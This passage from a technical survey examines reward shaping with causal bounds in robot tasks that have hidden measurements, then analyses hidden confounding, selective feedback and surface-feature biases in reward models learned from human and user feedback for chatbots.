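The mismatch between the shaping discount of 1 and the learning discount of γ affects the shaping theorem. When we add up the shaping terms, each step leaves over (1 − γ) times the potential of the state the learner enters. This leftover acts as a small permanent reward for being in states with high potential, and it could change which policy is best. The cap on the potential keeps it below β times the highest recorded reward, which is 10% of that reward when β is 0.1 and 0.1% when β is 0.001.

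The network's output therefore has no guarantee of being an upper bound, and whether it makes a good potential is a question for experiments.

### Eighteen robot tasks with hidden measurements

Juliani and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Four involve walking or running robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and the four-legged Ant. In the other two, from the Adroit collection, a robotic hand opens a door or moves a ball. The records contain two to four million steps per task from demonstrators of varying skill who had all measurements available. The experimenters created 18 settings by removing one or more measurements, such as a joint angle, from both the records and the learner's view.

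All learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions that encourages the policy to keep some randomness. One learned without shaping, and one used a recurrent network as memory. Three used shaping, with potentials from the causal bound, conservative Q-learning (CQL), or T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Training lasted one million steps for the walking robots and three million for the hand.

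The table divides each learner's best score by that of unshaped SAC in the same setting and then summarises the 18 ratios.

| Learner | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CQL shaping | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| T-REX shaping | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Causal shaping did better than the other two kinds of shaping on both measures. Its mean depends heavily on one Hopper setting, where it scored almost four times as much as the unshaped learner. Without that setting, the mean falls to 1.14. Judging by the median, a typical gain is around 9%.

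The learner with memory had the highest mean because it did very well in a few settings. It scored about nine times as much as the unshaped learner in two settings and four times as much in another. But it did worse than the unshaped learner in 11 of the 18 settings, including every Walker2D and Ant setting. The next table shows some individual scores, with standard deviations across random seeds.

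| Robot and hidden measurement | No shaping | Memory | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, torso angle | 2,073 ± 1,424 | 562 ± 72 | 2,252 ± 1,081 |
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 ± 1,123 | 2,432 ± 1,067 | 2,762 ± 836 |
| Hopper, leg angle | 3,283 ± 127 | 1,601 ± 1,548 | 3,582 ± 37 |
| Hopper, all four angles | 304 ± 30 | 460 ± 95 | 305 ± 15 |
| Hopper, all four turning speeds | 372 ± 19 | 3,468 ± 124 | 1,442 ± 1,449 |
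| HalfCheetah, forward speed | 896 ± 494 | 7,939 ± 851 | 1,103 ± 216 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 ± 208 | 1,105 ± 51 | 4,295 ± 373 |
| Ant, one turning speed | 3,750 ± 896 | 1,225 ± 448 | 2,963 ± 1,369 |
| Adroit door, arm angle | 1,472 ± 1,385 | −27 ± 1 | 1,725 ± 1,396 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the spread across seeds, and each setting had only five seeds, or three for the learner with memory. The Hopper setting with all four turning speeds hidden contributes most to the mean, but its standard deviation is larger than its score, so some runs learned to hop and others probably failed. By a rough calculation, causal shaping led the unshaped learner by more than three standard errors in only three of the 18 settings: Hopper without the leg angle, Hopper without its forward and vertical speeds, and Walker2D without its forward speed.

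The scores are also the best that each learner reached during training, and some learners later got worse. In the Walker2D setting, causal shaping's lead shrank from 655 points to 52 by the end of training. With final scores, its median ratio over all settings falls from 1.09 to about 1.04. Final scores favor causal shaping more in the door task, where the unshaped learner fell from 1,472 to 71 by the end, while the one with causal shaping still scored 1,289.

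Sometimes the main benefit of shaping was faster learning. When the leg angle was hidden, the Hopper with causal shaping matched a robot with full information after about 500,000 steps, while the unshaped Hopper took almost 900,000 to reach a lower peak. When the forward speed was hidden, the shaped Hopper reached a score of 3,000 in 400,000 steps, less than half the time the unshaped one took, although the shaped Hopper's best score was slightly lower.

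### When the bound helped

The clearest failure is on the Hopper with its torso and joint angles all hidden. Causal shaping scored 305, almost the same as no shaping, while a Hopper with full information scores about 3,500. CQL shaping did best with 557, which is still very low. A potential can direct exploration, but the learner's policy still depends only on what the robot can measure, and a policy without memory may be unable to balance when it has no information about posture.

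When only the turning speeds are hidden, memory almost completely solves the problem. Juliani and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of measurements. A more likely reason is that a learner can work out how fast the angles are changing if it remembers the last few. As in the Atari games, the hidden variables persist from one moment to the next, so the theory wouldn't cover these experiments even with an exact bound.

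To find out when causal shaping helps, Juliani and colleagues used a conditional independence test. It estimates how strongly a hidden measurement is related to future rewards, given the remaining measurements and the actions. Across nine versions of Hopper, causal shaping's advantage over no shaping tended to grow with the strength of this relationship, but it shrank again when the hidden measurements were essential to the task.

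The researchers conclude that the method works best when the hidden variable directly affects the reward. The results for forward speed, which largely determines the walking robots' reward, only partly support this. Hiding speed gave causal shaping a higher best score than no shaping for HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, but not for Hopper. The pattern may also arise partly because hiding a measurement that hardly matters leaves the unshaped learner performing almost as well as one with full information, so no potential can add much.

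A potential from expert records alone worked best, although potentials from medium or poor demonstrators still beat no shaping. This fits the first approximation above, which replaces the best action with the demonstrator's average one. Combining all the records worked about as well as using only the expert's, but learning was slightly slower.

The experiments don't establish that correcting for confounding caused the gains. CQL deliberately lowers its value estimates, so they would tend to be a poor potential for an optimistic learner even if the records were unconfounded. A better comparison would use ordinary value estimates from the same records, and repeat every test with unconfounded records from demonstrators that had only the learner's measurements. If causal shaping helped just as much with those records, its optimism would be the likely explanation for the gains.

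Tuning may also have favoured the shaped learners. The researchers tried four values of β for each task and kept the best, while the unshaped learner had no such setting. For HalfCheetah and Ant they chose 0.001, which gives the shaping little influence. They list choosing β among the main difficulties, along with estimating the outcomes of actions that the demonstrators rarely took.

Li and Bareinboim co-authored both shaping papers, and no other group appears to have published a replication of either. The code for the robot experiments is public, so others could add the missing comparisons and run more seeds.

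## Hidden variables in rewards learned from human feedback

In every example so far, the environment supplied the reward. A chatbot has no built-in reward, so developers usually learn one from people's opinions of its responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a network called a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original chatbot.

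Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the prompt is the state s and two responses x and x′ are the actions, it is

P(x preferred to x′ | s) = σ(r(s, x) − r(s, x′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If 75% of people prefer x, its reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The comparisons determine only such differences. Adding a number that depends on the prompt alone changes no prediction and doesn't affect which response is best, much like the potential of a starting state.

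### When users confound the data

A user's goals, expertise or mood can affect how they rate a response, but these are confounders only if they also influence which response the user sees. If one chatbot answers everybody and the records include its full input, they have no hidden influence on the response, because it depends only on recorded text and random numbers. An expert can change the response only by writing a different prompt, which is also available to the learner.

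Confounding becomes possible when users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries favourably. Confounding can also arise when records omit something the chatbot read, such as notes from earlier conversations.

Software can also make the choice. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a router that sends hard questions to a large model, which may then look worse than a small one. A learner can correct for this if the recorded prompt shows how hard the question was. They write that it is an open question whether prompts and logs generally contain enough information for this.

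Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are beginners, and their prompts don't show which is which. Users pick a terse or a step-by-step style from a menu, then compare the result with a standard response. Experts pick the terse style 90% of the time, and beginners pick the step-by-step style 90% of the time. The table shows how often each style beats the standard response.

| Style | Experts | Beginners | All users | Records |
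|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Step by step | 40% | 70% | 55% | 67% |

The records overstate how often users prefer each style to the standard response, because most of the people who rated a style had chosen it for good reason. They overstate this by 32 percentage points for the terse style and 12 for the step-by-step style, which reverses the ranking. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the terse style a reward of about 1.5 and the step-by-step style 0.7, relative to the standard response. It therefore predicts that 69% of users would prefer the terse style to the step-by-step style. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the true figure is about 49%. A chatbot trained on this reward would always be terse, and beginners would prefer its responses to the standard ones 10% of the time instead of 70%.

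If the program assigned styles at random, the recorded win rates would settle at 50% and 55%. The chatbot would then always answer step by step, which is the better single style but the wrong one for experts. This error comes from pooling people with different tastes, not from confounding. The chatbot can avoid it only with some clue to who is asking, such as a recorded trait or jargon in the prompt. If the clue were always reliable, the chatbot would beat the standard response 80% of the time.

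User traits also affect who writes the prompts. Suppose a company assigns styles at random, but 80% of its test users are experts. The terse style then wins 74% of its comparisons and the step-by-step style 46%. Both figures are correct for the test users, but they give the wrong ranking for the chatbot's usual users.

Raters' mood may also influence their ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give each rater a reward function that depends on their current state, so the recorded preferences average over states. For example, raters might prefer response A to B 40% of the time when calm and 70% when under strain. If a tenth of ratings come from strained raters, A wins 43% of comparisons. If half do, A wins 55% and becomes the recommended response.

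Neither hiring more raters under the same conditions nor assigning responses at random would correct this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state confound", but strain is a hidden confounder in the sense used here only if it also influences which responses a rater sees. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, and less comes from comparing chatbot responses.

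### Length and other visible features

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* describes reward models that favour long, confident responses with bullet points. The 2026 paper calls this "surface-feature confounding". But the learner can count the words in a response, so length isn't a hidden confounder. In the paper's diagram, the response causes its surface features, which then affect its predicted reward.

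Length can correlate with raters' approval for two reasons. Careful responses may tend to be longer, in which case comparing long and short versions of the same content would separate the effect of length from the effect of care. Alternatively, raters may like length itself, in which case the comparisons accurately reflect their preferences and the developer has to decide whether to reward length.

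*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on certain "causal" attributes of a response, while the fitted reward may also use "spurious" ones. Under this assumption, enough comparisons in which the attributes vary separately would show that the spurious ones have no effect. More data of the right kind solves this problem, but not hidden confounding.

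The right kind of data can be hard to collect, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. Because the comparisons came from a known reward function, the researchers could also train robots on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
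|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore encouraged the robot to keep moving the spoon back until it was behind the patient's head. The accuracy test didn't reveal the mistake because the test movements also came from the front.

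Deleting irrelevant features helped in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to spin its arm because speed was slightly correlated with reward. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs for the task. Sorting features into causal and spurious ones is therefore not always enough.

Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward model, and the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward couldn't see the food either, but it succeeded 99% of the time. This resembles hidden confounding, but the hidden variable, whether food spills, is largely a consequence of how the robot moves. The reward model went wrong because it relied on correlations that no longer held once the robot moved differently.

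Newer methods try to make reward models ignore such features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. On mathematics problems, the reward model's average reward hardly changed with answer length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). Adding flattering phrases to the test responses lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 points on new ones. These results show that the reward model is less sensitive to length and flattery, but not that it would recover the right ranking if users' hidden traits had influenced the responses they saw.

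Another approach is to ask people why they prefer a response. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the data change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. Reasons could also help with hidden confounders, since a user who writes "I'm new to this" reveals the variable missing from the records in the example above.

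### Ratings from people who choose to give them

Most users never rate a response. If 10% of users do and 80% of their ratings are positive, the share of all users who like the response could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, by the same reasoning as the natural bounds. Assigning responses at random doesn't narrow this range, because users still decide whether to rate.

Some signals have no negative form. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying a response, which users do only if they are satisfied and have a reason to copy it. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 80% like a conversational reply and 5% of those copy it. The copying rates are 30% and 4%, so the factual answer looks far better even though fewer users like it.

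Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the probability p that a user is satisfied and another to estimate the probability t that a satisfied user would act. If a user didn't copy a response, the probability that they liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The probability is 43% for the factual answer and 79% for the conversational reply. The method uses these probabilities as partial labels, updates both networks and repeats.

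Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings, from which they simulated the copying. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the ratings that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

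Most of the improvement over the naive method was therefore available from existing techniques. The method also has an identification problem, because the records determine only the product pt. A 30% copying rate fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 as well as p = 0.3 and t = 1. The theorem that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. In the experiments, the language model underneath the two networks may have supplied the missing information, especially since the default model was a trained reward model. Real users' reasons for copying could be harder to guess than the simulated ones.

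Companies have trained reward models on real user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one that predicts whether a user will give a response a "Love" reaction, with no reaction counted as zero. The model favoured some unsafe responses. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the developers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this preference.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports several problems with thumbs-up ratings on chatbots in commercial use:

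- Users often skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between kinds of conversation, so the reward model could do well by recognising the kind and ignoring quality.
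- The reward model relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The clarifying questions are a case of selective feedback, while the farewell phrases combine selective feedback with a misleading visible feature. Earlier satisfaction is closer to a confounder, because a user's mood can affect both their rating and what they write, which in turn affects the response. But the learner can observe part of that mood in the text.

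After a more direct use of these signals failed, the developers used them only to help rank several responses to the same prompt. This is a sensible precaution because an error that adds the same amount to the score of every response in a conversation does not affect the ranking, although the bias towards long answers remains.

### Combining a small experiment with large records

Randomly assigning models to users removes the confounding from their choices, but it disrupts their work, so companies keep such experiments small. Jin and Syrgkanis show how to get more from them:

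1. Assign models at random for a small number of requests, and train a reward model to predict the users' ratings from the prompt and response.
2. Run every candidate model on a large set of stored prompts.
3. Score the new responses with the reward model and average the scores for each candidate.

They prove that this identifies each model's average rating if the experiment covers the kinds of responses the candidates produce. A hidden trait may affect the rating, but it must not affect the response once the prompt and the model are fixed. This is plausible for a single response but fails in a longer conversation, because an expert and a beginner will reply differently to the same answer and so receive different answers later. The method gives averages over users, so the chatbot in the earlier example couldn't use it to learn which style a particular person wants.

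The large confounded log isn't needed for the proof, but it can reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this using summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, and four types of simulated user with different priorities. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model's average rating fell below the best model's on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model trained only on 2,000 entries from the confounded log had a regret of 0.0128. One trained only on ratings from the experiment had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 ratings and 0.0121 with 200.

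The confounding in this test evidently did little harm, and the differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so the log's size shouldn't affect it, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one. The experiment mattered more under a stricter scoring rule, where each type of user cared mostly about one quality and only excellent summaries scored well. The average regret was then 0.038 for the experiment alone, 0.042 for the best-known way of combining the two sources and about 0.048 for the log alone. The articles and summaries were real, but the researchers built both the log and the experiment from the same stored ratings, so the test doesn't show how strong confounding is among real users.

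### Causal bounds and language models

Without an experiment, developers could adjust for recorded user traits or look for an instrument. Frauen and colleagues cite an instrumental-variable method for preference data by Xia and co-authors. Causal bounds would require neither recorded traits nor an instrument, but no published study appears to have applied causal value bounds to a language model's reward. In a paper for an August 2026 conference, Frauen and colleagues list partial identification and sensitivity analysis of preference data as opportunities for future research. *CIVeX* (2026), a related paper on checking the actions of language agents, cites Manski's book on partial identification.

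One obstacle is that the causal Bellman equation Li and colleagues use in Causal DQN needs a lowest and a highest possible reward, and a Bradley–Terry reward has neither. A win rate against a standard response has both, because it lies between 0 and 1. In the example with two styles, the natural bounds on the win rate are 0.41 to 0.91 for the terse style and about 0.34 to 0.84 for the step-by-step style. These ranges overlap, as expected with one set of confounded records.

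The number of possible responses is a bigger obstacle. A chatbot rarely writes the same long response twice, so the propensity of any one response is close to zero and the bounds on its reward are close to 0 and 1. Bounds can be informative only for broad choices, such as a style or a model, and only when there are few options. With the 20 models in the summary test, the bounds would cover 95% of the possible range on average. Treating each word as a separate action wouldn't help much. If the records show which model wrote a response and its full input, the choice of words is not confounded, and worst-case bounds would only add unnecessary caution.

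Conversations raise a further difficulty because a person's expertise persists from one message to the next. This violates the causal Bellman equation's assumption that hidden variables are drawn afresh at each step. The treatment-sequence bounds don't need that assumption, but they would soon become too wide to be useful.

A sensitivity analysis of a single choice seems more practical. If we apply the marginal sensitivity model to the two styles, the terse style stays ahead only while Λ is below about 1.8, but the true value of Λ in the example is 9.
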